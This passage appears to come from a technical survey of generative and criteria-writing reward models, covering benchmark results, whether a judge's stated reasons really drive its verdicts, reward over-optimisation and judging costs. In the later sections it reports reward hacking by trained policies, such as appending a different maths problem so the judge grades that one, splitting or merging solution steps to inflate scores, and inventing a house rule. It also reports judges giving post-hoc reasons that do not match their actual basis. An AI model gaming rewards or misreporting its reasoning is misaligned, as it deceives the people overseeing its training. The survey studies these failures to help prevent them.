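| DeepSeek-GRM | Average of four tests | Yes | Yes | 67.5 | 69.9 |
| RM-R1, before distillation | RewardBench | Yes | Yes | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to judge | Average of four tests | Yes | No | 74.7 | 75.6 |
| Tulu3-8B, trained to judge | Average of four tests | Yes | No | 55.0 | 52.8 |
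| Qwen3-8B, untrained | RewardBench 2 | No | No | 57.0 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | RewardBench 2 | No | No | 68.3 | 68.7 |
| Rubric-ARM | RewardBench 2 | No | Yes | 62.0 | 60.8 |

Criteria made verdicts more accurate for both models that had trained with them and could see the answers. C2 also meets these two conditions, and its gain was larger. Results were mixed for models that could see the answers but had not trained with criteria, and for models that wrote criteria from the query alone. No team varied the two conditions separately with the same judge, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

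The Rubric-ARM row is the most surprising, since its developers trained the writer specifically to help this judge. The criteria lowered accuracy even more on RewardBench, from 85.5% to 79.4%. Even without criteria, Rubric-ARM's judge beats the untrained Qwen3-8B it started from by five points on RewardBench 2. Training seems to have made it a better judge in general, which may account for part of the accuracy that its developers attribute to the criteria. However, Yue and colleagues ran the system with their own set-up, and RM-R1 also scored lower in their tests than in its developers' tests.

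Seeing the answers can't be essential, because the annotators of RubricBench didn't see them. They knew from experience what tends to go wrong with a request like the SQL conversion. A model that can't anticipate such problems may need an example. Fu and colleagues tested this by showing the writer a sample answer it had produced itself, rather than one of the answers being compared. With GPT-OSS-120B as both writer and judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 52.3% to 64.4%.

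Having the model write criteria from five points of view (a user, a subject expert, a teacher, an AI researcher and a linguist) added a further ten points. For the NASDAQ request, the combined list did include an admission that covering every company is impractical. Longer lists also produce fewer ties, which alone can raise accuracy. But in a test with a smaller model, five sets of criteria from the same general point of view reached only 43.9%, against 51.2% for the five roles. The experiments show how to write better criteria, but without a baseline that uses no criteria, they don't show whether the judge needed them.

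Gains in accuracy are harder to interpret when the model writing the criteria sees both candidate answers, because it can judge which is better, which it couldn't do from a sample answer alone. In Kawabata and Sugawara's experiments, criteria from Qwen3-32B raised Tulu3-8B's score on JudgeBench from 35.8% to 59.2%. JudgeBench consists largely of problems with a known solution, where general advice about quality shouldn't help a weak model that much. Qwen3-32B had read both answers, so it may have worked out which one was right and written criteria that only this answer could meet.

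## Do the written criteria explain the verdict?

If Qwen3-32B worked out the right answer before it wrote its criteria, the criteria describe a choice it had already made and did not guide it. Advocates of criteria-writing reward models expect the criteria to guide the choice. Chen and colleagues argue that reasoning before the verdict makes RM-R1 more interpretable. A developer who reads RM-R1's evaluation of the sickle-cell answers will take the 40% weight on accuracy as a reason for its choice.

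Critics object that a model trained with outcome-only reinforcement learning can choose a response by a surface feature such as length, then write judgements that support the choice. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* calls this post-hoc rationalisation.

### Why a wrong reason often earns the full reward

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, attribute the problem to the small number of possible verdicts. If the answer to a maths problem is 847, a faulty derivation will almost never reach it. A pairwise judge has only two options, so it will pick the right one half the time even when its reasoning is worthless. Developers who train models on maths often remove or rewrite true-or-false questions, but a pairwise reward model has to choose between A and B.

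Suppose a judge finds the decisive difference on 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It is right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its right verdicts are lucky. In general, if such a judge has accuracy $a$, the lucky share of its right verdicts is

$$\frac{1-a}{a}$$

which comes to a third at 75% accuracy. A shortcut can do better than a guess. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, a judge that goes by length earns the reward on 60% of pairs, and GRPO reinforces its stated reasons as strongly as sound ones.

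In one example, a generative reward model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution and correctly rejected the one that mainly blamed the weakness of Louis XVI. Its critique described both answers as factually correct and praised the structure of the one it chose, but the human annotator had objected to historical errors in the rejected answer.

To measure how common this is, Wang, Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, whose annotators also wrote down their reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's critique with the annotator's. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the annotator's main points, so a valid reason the annotator hadn't mentioned would also count as a flaw. Among right verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. On maths problems, right answers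 with faulty solutions were very rare for every model.

### Rationale consistency

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turned this kind of comparison into a finer measure, rationale consistency. GPT-5 splits an annotator's explanation into separate points, keeping those that cite something concrete and dropping general praise. The judge lists its own reasons before its verdict, and another language model matches the two lists. Each match gets a score from 0 to 1, and each reason can match only one human point, so a single broad reason can't count several times. If $S_k$ is the best total score for example $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of human points, rationale consistency over $N$ examples is

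$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

This is the average recall, the share of the human points that the judge found.

In one example, a user wanted "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, built on the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". Answer A consists of four ads with hashtags, and answer B of three short, labelled options. The human expert chose B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3. Their reasons were very different:

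| Human point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, and B does | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters, and B doesn't | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |
| Recall | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

o3-mini praised B's emojis, its labels, and its heading, which announces that the ads are under 100 characters. It gave credit for the announcement without checking the length. The last human point is a fault in the winning answer, so a judge that lists only the winner's merits would miss it.

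The human points are also open to dispute. A's first ad has 119 characters with hashtags and 95 without, and the user didn't say whether the limit was in characters or words.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 language models, and the best scored only about 0.4. o3-mini matched the human verdicts about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Using DeepSeek-R1 or a weaker Qwen model as the matching model gave nearly identical scores. The ranking of the judges was also similar on a separate set of creative-writing pairs with different annotators.

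A score of 0.4 is better than it sounds. The researchers kept examples with three to seven human points but limited the judges to a fixed number of reasons, such as five. With a limit of five, even a perfect judge could find only five of seven points, or 71%. A second human expert wouldn't list exactly the same points either, so that expert's score would be a fairer ceiling than 1.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

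The same team then used the human points in training. They multiplied two rewards, one for the verdict and one for the reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{reasons}}$$

The reward for the verdict is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and good reasons earn nothing if the verdict is wrong. The reward for reasons also depends on their order. At each matching reason, one calculates the share of reasons so far that match, then adds these shares and divides by the number of human points. If there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons each match one, the reward for reasons is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the first two reasons matched instead, it would be (1 + 1)/4, or 0.50, so the judge gains by putting the most important reasons first.

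The table gives rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 and on the creative-writing pairs. The last column shows how many of the judge's reasons praise one answer without comparing it with the other.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing | One-sided praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| Outcome-only reinforcement learning | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
| Verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

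Training on the outcome alone made the model's reasons worse than they were before training. The model stopped doing demanding checks, such as locating the error in a program, and made vaguer statements, such as that the code had a logical error. The reward for the verdict rose almost identically under both methods, so developers who watched only that reward wouldn't have noticed the reasons getting worse.

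The combined reward raised consistency by 12 points on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing. The model may have learned more about what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention than about how to find the decisive difference in any pair of responses. Verdicts still improved on other tests. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% after outcome-only training.

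Wang, Wang and colleagues use a similar reward. A correct verdict earns a score of 1, plus a bonus if the critique's main points match the annotator's closely enough. The similarity measure penalises both missing and extra points. When the team measured only how many of the annotator's points a critique included, the model learned to exploit the reward, presumably because a long enough list will include almost any point an annotator might make.

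They also tested whether a model needs a human critique to judge other critiques, using 49 that they had labelled as sound or flawed. GPT-5-mini agreed with the labels 49% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and 86% of the time when it compared them with the main points of a human critique. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73% and 92%. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that language models don't judge reasons reliably without a human critique for comparison.

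Most preference data have no human critiques, so Wang, Wang and colleagues train a scalar model to predict the bonus, and keep updating it as the reward model's critiques change. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed, and rewarding only the verdict elsewhere, did worse than giving no bonus.

The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 63.4% over seven tests, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores.) The critiques changed more than the accuracy. They contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, up from 1,633 after outcome-only training, and used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. *EnGRICH* (2026) extends the comparison by marking each point as matched, missing or incorrect in a critique. The reward model then revises the critique without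 seeing the preference label.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, replace most of the human critiques with reference judgements by Gemini 3 Pro. For pairs with only a label, Gemini writes a justification of the labelled preference. For HelpSteer3, it combines the reviews of several annotators. The reward model earns 1 point only if its verdict is right and a second language model finds that its critique covers the decisive points of the reference. Lai and colleagues call a right verdict with mismatched reasons "spurious correctness". These are the results for two Qwen models on HelpSteer3:

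| Model and training | Preference accuracy | Right verdicts with mismatched reasons | Verdict and reasons both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% |
| 8B, outcome-only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| 14B, outcome-only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

Training only on outcomes clearly worsened the larger model's reasons but not the smaller model's, so the decline isn't inevitable. R-Align improved both models' reasons. Better reasons also seem to help reward models that are used to train policies.

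The 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 built on an ordinary Qwen model had mismatched reasons in 32.9% of its correct verdicts, compared with 50.7% for the version of the same size built on a reasoning model. Both write criteria for chat queries in the same way, so the training behind a reward model may matter more than the written format.

Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest rate on HelpSteer3, at 5.6%, but it also wrote the references and graded the critiques against them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is 12.4%, less than half what Wang, Wang and colleagues measured for it on the same dataset. The gap could come from different definitions of a match or from similarities between the two Gemini models. Lai and colleagues checked the grading against human annotators. They acknowledge that a pair can have several valid justifications, but argue that this matters little because the strongest models, including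 some from other developers, mostly agree with the references.

Any model that checks reasons might need checking too. Liang, Wang and colleagues, in *DUAL RM*, compare this regress to a Matryoshka doll. Their alternative is to reward written reasoning for its effect on response quality rather than for its correctness.

### STEP-GRM: checking one criterion at a time

The methods above treat a critique as a list of reasons. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* divides evaluation into three decisions: which criteria matter, which answer is better on each, and which is better overall. A preference label covers only the last decision, so STEP-GRM adds a training signal for each of the other two.

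For the choice of criteria, it uses a reference rubric, a good list of criteria for the pair. The model first writes an evaluation without seeing this list. The same model then rereads its own text with the list in its prompt, and the system compares how likely each word is in the two situations. For a word $z_t$ in context $s_t$, or $s_t^{+}$ with the reference rubric added, the gap and the resulting weight are

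$$\Delta_t = \log \pi(z_t \mid s_t^{+}) - \log \pi(z_t \mid s_t), \qquad g_t = \sigma(5\,\Delta_t)$$

Suppose the model has written that the note to the neighbour must be short. If "short" had a probability of 10% without the list and 30% with it, the weight is above 0.99, and training makes the word more likely. If the probabilities were reversed, the weight would be below 0.01. The model thus learns to write without the list what it would have written with it.

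STEP-GRM checks the judgements on single criteria with a probe, a separate 4-billion-parameter model. The probe is given the query, both answers and one criterion, and outputs A, B or tie. It isn't given the other criteria or the final verdict, and its weights stay frozen so that it can't adapt to the model it is checking. The reward model is rewarded according to the share of its judgements that match the probe's. Suppose it picks the short note to the neighbour and rates it better on length, clarity and friendliness. If the probe agrees on length and clarity but rates the long note friendlier, the reward model gets two thirds of this reward.

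When people rate several qualities at once, their general impression tends to influence every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect. Research on language-model judges has found related effects, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows the common advice to judge each criterion separately.

The table shows how each part of STEP-GRM affects its results on HelpSteer3. Local accuracy is the share of the model's single-criterion judgements that agree with the human judgements, counting only criteria that match a human criterion. Process consistency measures how well the model's criteria match the human ones.

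| Training | Verdict accuracy | Local accuracy | Process consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8% | 58.6% | 30.2% |
| Outcome-only reinforcement learning | 74.9% | 54.3% | 27.4% |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.6% | 56.5% | 32.5% |
| STEP-GRM without the reference rubric | 76.2% | 63.4% | 28.8% |
| STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 65.8% | 35.3% |

Outcome-only training raised verdict accuracy by about two points but lowered local accuracy by more than four, as one would expect if the model increasingly adjusted its single judgements to fit the winner. When the developers left out the probe's reward but kept measuring the probe's agreement with the model, agreement fell sharply as the verdicts improved. Of the two additions, the probe mainly improves the single judgements, while the reference rubric mainly improves the criteria.

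The probe isn't fully independent of the halo effect. It learned from evaluations in which a large Qwen model judged all the criteria and the overall winner in one text. If the large model tended to favour its overall winner on every criterion, the probe may have learned the same bias. But the probe never sees the rest of the evaluation, so it can reproduce this bias only by first predicting the winner itself.

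### Did the reasons cause the verdict?

Rationale consistency, R-Align and STEP-GRM all compare a model's reasons with reasons from another source. A match shows that the model produced the reasons people find convincing, but not that its verdict depended on them.

In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is clinical. The reward model chooses the sympathetic reply and explains that its bulleted list is easy to scan. Lai and colleagues rightly count this as a bad reason, but it may well be an accurate account of why the model chose that reply. After training with R-Align, the model might cite empathy and still choose the reply for its bullet points, and it would earn the full reward on this pair.

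When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for its reasons alone, its verdicts began to contradict those reasons. The combined reward prevents open contradictions, but a model that chooses by length and repeats the annotators' usual points can still earn that reward on every pair where length gives the right answer.

Testing whether the criteria cause the verdict requires changing the criteria, keeping the answers fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes. For reward models, Kawabata and Sugawara's test of good and bad criteria comes closest, and it shows that criteria can change a verdict. However, the judges in that test read criteria that another model had written. A model that writes its criteria and verdict in one text might choose a winner before it writes the first criterion, and swapping in outside criteria can't reveal that. The small drop in DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy with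 outside criteria doesn't answer the question either, because verdicts that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in the accuracy figure.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted changed verdicts directly. They used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians, and had a language model reverse the meaning of one criterion per conversation, which should reverse the verdict on each answer. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict correctly in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. It did little better when the criterion stayed the same and the answer changed from meeting it to violating it, reversing 37.7% of its verdicts. The judge therefore seems to have had trouble with the whole task, not just with criteria. Some of the reversed criteria may also have been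 unclear, and the results provide little evidence about stronger judges.

Removing the criteria can also have little effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked answers to medical questions, once with five explicit criteria and once on overall quality alone. The two rankings were very similar, and only answers of nearly equal quality changed places. The judges' bias towards their own answers also barely changed, at 1.22 positions with criteria and 1.26 without. This suggests that stating the criteria did little to determine the order, though the judges may have applied much the same standards both times.

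One can also leave the criteria alone and change the facts that a model cites. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this for language models that decide whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the medical record so that the model's stated reasons no longer applied. If those reasons were decisive, the model should then have accepted the patient. GPT-5 did so in 59.5% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 65.0%. Asking a model for every change that would make the patient eligible raised its rate only to 57.7%. Judging answers is a different task, but the method would transfer easily. If a reward model rejects a note because it exceeds the word limit, one can shorten the note and have the model judge it again.

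In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small language models judge two paraphrases of the same summary, with false labels saying which came from a language model and which from an older program. They then corrected the labels. This should have made no difference, but the models revised their verdicts in 76 to 85% of cases. When asked to go through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, they still revised 76 to 82% of their verdicts.

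Judging by criteria made the bias toward longer text worse. Padding a summary with redundant text raised the share of verdicts in its favour by 4 to 11 percentage points under a plain prompt and by 9 to 14 points with the four criteria. A judge with this bias can describe the padding as completeness.

A stricter procedure worked much better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, and couldn't change them afterwards. It then scored the summaries from these notes alone. Changing the labels changed only 5 to 22% of verdicts, and padding changed at most 2%. The procedure also produced more ties, and the team tested it only on summaries. Its main advantage is that the judge has to base its verdict on the notes, though a biased judge could still write biased notes.

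One can go further and have a simple program compute the verdict from the judge's answers to yes-or-no questions, so that the criteria determine the verdict by construction. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of criteria then matters in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. Their judges graded security reports, and a report had to pass every check. About 96% of correct reports passed when each case had six handwritten checks. That fell to about 4% with twelve checks written by a language model, mostly because the model's checks required things the task didn't, such as advice on fixing the problem. Swapping the judge for another model changed these figures by only a few points.

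A verdict that requires a response to pass every check is easy to explain but can be too rigid. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct answers, and these errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct answers pass. In a dataset of responses that people had labelled for faithfulness to their sources, 41% of the faithful ones passed ten separate checks. When the judge read the same checks as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, 75% passed. The judge could overlook a minor failure, as the annotators had, but its verdict could no longer be calculated from the checks. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 also leave the overall verdict to the model.

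Editing tests also work for a Bradley-Terry reward model, since they require only its scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a separate model to suggest why a reward model prefers one answer, in terms of features that a small edit could add or remove. These features can be real merits, such as better reasoning, or shortcuts, such as unnecessary length or a confident tone. RM-Bench's Schrödinger's cat example is an edit of this kind. The score barely changed, which shows that the reward model gave the error little weight, and no written critique was needed to find this out.

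## Which kind of reward model trains better models, and at what cost

In the Schrödinger's cat example, changing one word made an answer wrong but barely changed the reward model's score. During reinforcement learning, the policy constantly makes such changes to its answers, and any change that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it improves the answer. Over thousands of steps, the policy drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates, and a test on a fixed set of pairs may contain hardly any such answers.

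### Why accuracy is a poor guide to training

One can write the reward model's score $\hat{r}$ as the true value $u$ of an answer plus an error:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = u(x,y) + \varepsilon(x,y)$$

A reward model can be accurate on average over the pairs people compared and still fail when used to train another model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026). Optimisation favours high scores, so it concentrates on answers where the error $\varepsilon$ is large and positive.

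Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it rates any answer with an apology above all others, and one answer in 100 contains an apology. A random pair includes exactly one such answer about 2% of the time, so the flaw lowers preference accuracy by at most two points. In best-of-16 selection, however, an answer with an apology wins 15% of the time, and with 100 candidates this rises to 63%. Reinforcement learning amplifies the flaw further, because every step makes apologies more common.

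*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers with apologies, the policy kept exploiting this pattern, and the training run collapsed.

Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024, including one by Leo Gao and colleagues, as evidence that reward models with high accuracy on fixed datasets can do badly when used to train other models.

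The spacing of the scores also affects training. GRPO can take its rewards from a program, a language model that applies criteria, or a scalar reward model (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026), but in each case it uses only an answer's score relative to its group. If a Bradley-Terry reward model scores one of eight answers far above the rest, GRPO pushes that answer up with a weight close to 2.65 and the others down with about 0.38 each, so the differences among those seven almost disappear. With evenly spaced scores, the top answer would get a weight of only 1.53. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on video generation, attributes over-optimisation to such outliers. Training its Bradley-Terry model on ties as well as wins reduced the weights of the top-ranked videos.

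A reward model that scores out of ten often gives answers the same score, and the policy learns nothing from comparing tied answers. If seven of eight answers get an 8 and the other gets a 7, GRPO pushes the lower-scored answer down with a weight of 2.65, even though the same reward model might have given it an 8 on a second run.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that a Bradley-Terry score doesn't show how uncertain it is. Repeated samples from a generative reward model could show this, since scores that range from 4 to 9 for the same answer are less reliable than a consistent 7. DeepSeek-GRM's voting doesn't use this information because it sums the scores.

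### What happened to the policies

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* reports the most informative head-to-head test. It trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on preferences from different reward models, including the paper's own STEP-GRM, which gets separate training on its criteria and single judgements. It then measures the resulting policies' win rates on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The last column averages one win rate from Arena-Hard and two from AlpacaEval, one of them corrected for length. The policy averaged 40.3 before training.

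| Source of the preferences | Type | Accuracy, average of RewardBench and RM-Bench | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Scalar | 79.1 | 42.2 |
| Skywork, 2024 version | Scalar | 80.6 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | Generative | 79.6 | 37.7 |
| Rubric-RM | Generative | 76.3 | 47.1 |
| STEP-GRM, 4B | Generative | 79.7 | 46.9 |
| STEP-GRM, 8B | Generative | 81.5 | 48.8 |

(Rubric-RM judges text and has nothing to do with the image judge RubricRM. The accuracy given for Skywork is that of its 27-billion-parameter model, which may not be the version that supplied the preferences.)

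A reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how good the policy trained with it will be. Rubric-RM is almost three points less accurate than ArmoRM, but its policy is nearly five points better. GPT-4o is as accurate as the smaller STEP-GRM, yet training on GPT-4o's preferences made the policy worse. GPT-4o compared two answers directly in the accuracy test but scored each answer separately for the DPO data, so coarse scores may have caused the poor result.

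Among the reward models that write criteria, the larger STEP-GRM beats the Skywork model by 1.7 points, while the smaller STEP-GRM and Rubric-RM only match it. The lead can't be attributed to written criteria alone, because STEP-GRM also learned from evaluations by a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its preference pairs came from Skywork's own collection plus three others. The comparison also leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer scalar model. In Skywork's reinforcement learning experiment, V2 trained a policy that scored nine points higher than the one its predecessor trained, so it would have been a much stronger baseline.

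Kawabata and Sugawara compared C2, whose judge can reject bad criteria, with a reward model that reasons in text but writes no criteria. The policy wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 queries, and each reward model ran a tournament among the answers to produce preference pairs for DPO. The AlpacaEval figures below are corrected for answer length.

| Policy | Test | Before training | Trained without criteria | Trained with C2 |
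|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 12.8 | 19.0 | 25.0 |
| Tulu3-8B | Arena-Hard | 13.3 | 21.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.4 | 38.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard | 70.1 | 71.8 | 74.6 |

C2 improved both policies, but it helped Tulu3 about twice as much as Qwen3, even though its advantage in preference accuracy had been slightly larger with Qwen3. Kawabata and Sugawara suspect that Qwen3's earlier training had made its answers more alike, leaving even a good judge little to choose between. In this comparison, they didn't give the simpler judge extra votes to match C2's longer output, though they had in one of the accuracy tests.

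A reward model that gives better reasons can also train a better policy. Wang, Liu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on supervised data, then trained it by reinforcement learning with one of two generative reward models. One reward model had been trained with a reward for verdicts alone, and the other with the combined reward for verdicts and reasons. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, the policy's score rose from 41.1% to 62.0% with the first and to 69.1% with the second. On hard prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

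The seven-point gain on creative writing is well outside the margin of error. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute it to the hidden constraints in such requests, such as required plot elements and strict word limits, which a less thorough judge misses. The weaker reward model had already added 21 points, so most of the improvement over the starting point came from having any reward model.

The table shows how these tests differ, together with two studies of pairwise training described below.

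| Study | Training method | Strong scalar baseline | Who judged the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP-GRM | DPO | Skywork's 2024 model | A language model |
| C2 | DPO | None | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | None | A language model |
| MatrixReward | GRPO | None | The judge used in training |
| RankBuffer | GRPO | None | The judge used in training |

Only one of the five studies compares a reward model that writes criteria with a strong scalar reward model, and all five use language models to evaluate the trained policies. This favours generative reward models if the evaluator tends to prefer the same responses as they do. The problem is worst when the same model both provides the reward and evaluates the policy, because a policy that has learned to exploit that model would also score well on the final test, and over-optimisation would be mistaken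 for improvement.

### How policies exploit criteria

When a judge misapplies a criterion in a test on stored answers, the error only adds noise. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that during reinforcement learning, a systematic mistake gives the policy an incentive to exploit it.

Incomplete criteria are one thing the policy can exploit. The criteria for the note to the drumming neighbour were the word limit, a clear request for quiet after ten and a friendly tone. A note that cites a made-up house rule against drumming after ten can meet all three. If the judge rates this request as clearer than an honest one, the policy will learn to invent rules.

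Lenient or gullible judges give it another. *ScalePRM* (2025) documents three exploits by policies that learned maths from a generative reward model:

- The policy appended another problem to its answer. The reward model evaluated that problem instead of the real one and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the real test fell to nearly zero.
- When part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the policy chopped simple operations into many tiny ones. Three correct steps out of four earn 0.75, but 19 out of 20 earn 0.95.
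- Under another formula, the policy put its whole solution into a single step, because one correct step out of one earns full marks.

The last two tricks exploit the formula that combines the judgements, so a perfectly honest judge wouldn't have prevented them.

Yu and colleagues try to close such loopholes in a system for questions about images. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model only extracts the value from the answer, and a program checks it. The extracting model isn't given the correct value because it might copy that instead. The model that judges the remaining criteria isn't given the image because it might solve the problem itself and credit an answer that never stated the solution.

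They also divide criteria into essential and additional ones. An answer that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets no reward, so a policy can't make up for a wrong result with good presentation. They also stretch the scores within each group to separate answers with similar scores. For example, if a group's answers score between 0.91 and 0.99 on copying a text, and the pass mark is below 0.91, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. This gives the policy a clear signal to remove the last mistakes.

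Across 15 benchmarks, models trained with this system scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, depending on the training data, than models trained with a program that checks only the final result. Audits also found fewer undeserved passes. The judge, which was trained by reinforcement learning, got 95.0% of individual criteria right. Models could still exploit its errors, because with six criteria per answer and independent errors, only 74% of answers would be judged correctly on every criterion.

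It is unclear whether criteria are easier to exploit than a scalar score, because these studies don't train the same policy against both and measure when each fails. There are some reasons to think criteria are harder to exploit. A Bradley-Terry score has no upper limit, so a policy can keep gaining by adding apologies or headings, whereas a score out of ten stops rising at ten. If the criteria change from sample to sample, a trick that satisfies one list may fail on the next. Developers can also fill any gaps they notice in the criteria.

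However, a judge that reasons in text can be misled by the text it reads, as the appended maths problem shows. Criteria written in advance stay the same each time the policy sees a query, so the policy has repeated chances to learn what they omit. Readable criteria also help only if people read them, and a training run produces too many evaluations for people to check more than a sample. A fluent critique that favours a bad answer is also harder to spot than a suspiciously high score.

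### What the judging costs

Suppose a query has 300 tokens, the policy writes eight answers of 500 tokens each, and one written evaluation takes 400 tokens. The table shows how much text each design processes for this group of answers.

| Reward model | Judgements | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 8 | 6,400 | 0 |
| Generative, pointwise, one sample | 8 | 6,400 | 3,200 |
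| Generative, pointwise, eight votes | 64 | 51,200 | 25,600 |
| Generative, pairwise, one sample | 28 | 36,400 | 11,200 |
| Generative, pairwise, eight votes | 224 | 291,200 | 89,600 |

The policy wrote 4,000 tokens for the group, so the pairwise judge with eight votes writes 22 times as many tokens as the policy. DeepSeek-GRM writes fewer because it scores all the answers in one text. If that text takes 1,000 tokens, eight votes take 8,000.

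A model needs about as much arithmetic to read a token as to write one, but writing takes much longer because the model can read all the tokens of a finished answer at once and must write an evaluation one token at a time. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) estimates that a language model takes half a second to five seconds to write a decision, while a specialised single-pass model takes 10 to 70 milliseconds to make one, and that their costs can differ by a factor of 40 to 400. These rough estimates are for decision models in general and depend on model size and hardware.

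### Are pairwise comparisons worth the price?

*MatrixReward* measures the benefit of the extra comparisons. A larger model writes three to five criteria for each query in advance. During training, a judge compares every pair of the policy's eight answers on every criterion. An answer that beats five of the other seven on accuracy, for example, scores 5/7 on that criterion. The method gives more weight to criteria that separate the answers well and less to criteria that largely repeat another one.

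It then builds two imaginary answers, one with the group's best result on every criterion and one with the worst. If an answer's distance from the best is $D^{+}$ and its distance from the worst is $D^{-}$, its reward is

$$r = \frac{D^{-}}{D^{+} + D^{-}}$$

An answer at a distance of 0.1 from the best and 0.3 from the worst earns 0.75. Averaging the weighted win rates produced a policy that scored 59.8 over four benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for the full method. The table compares the full method with two alternatives, all with Qwen3-8B as the policy.

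| Reward | Judge calls per group | Judge tokens in total | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise score (DAPO) | 8 | 0.07 billion | 56.1 |
| All pairs compared (RRC-SCR) | 28 | 0.58 billion | 61.8 |
| MatrixReward, all criteria in one call | 28 | 0.52 billion | 62.2 |
| MatrixReward, one criterion per call | 112 | 2.00 billion | 63.0 |

Moving from pointwise scores to comparisons adds about six points but uses seven to eight times as many tokens. Judging each criterion in a separate call then almost quadruples token use and adds only 0.8 points.

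The fairest test of pairwise judging keeps MatrixReward's weights and distances but uses pointwise scores instead of win rates. That version averages 57.9, so the comparisons add 5.2 points. Most of this gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the gap is 13.0 points. The gap is 4.3 on Arena-Hard v2 and less than two on each of WildBench and WritingBench. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard count wins in direct comparisons, which the policy was also trained to achieve, and the judge was the same model throughout. The benefit for users may therefore be closer to the smaller gaps.

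*RankBuffer* (2026) gets most of the benefit with fewer comparisons by reusing old answers. For each query, it keeps a short list of reference answers, ordered from worst to best. The list starts with four answers, which divide the scale into five intervals. The judge places each new answer in one of these intervals with a single call. Only answers that land in the same interval need another call to rank them against each other. The method then converts the complete ranking into evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1, so the rewards contain no ties or outliers.

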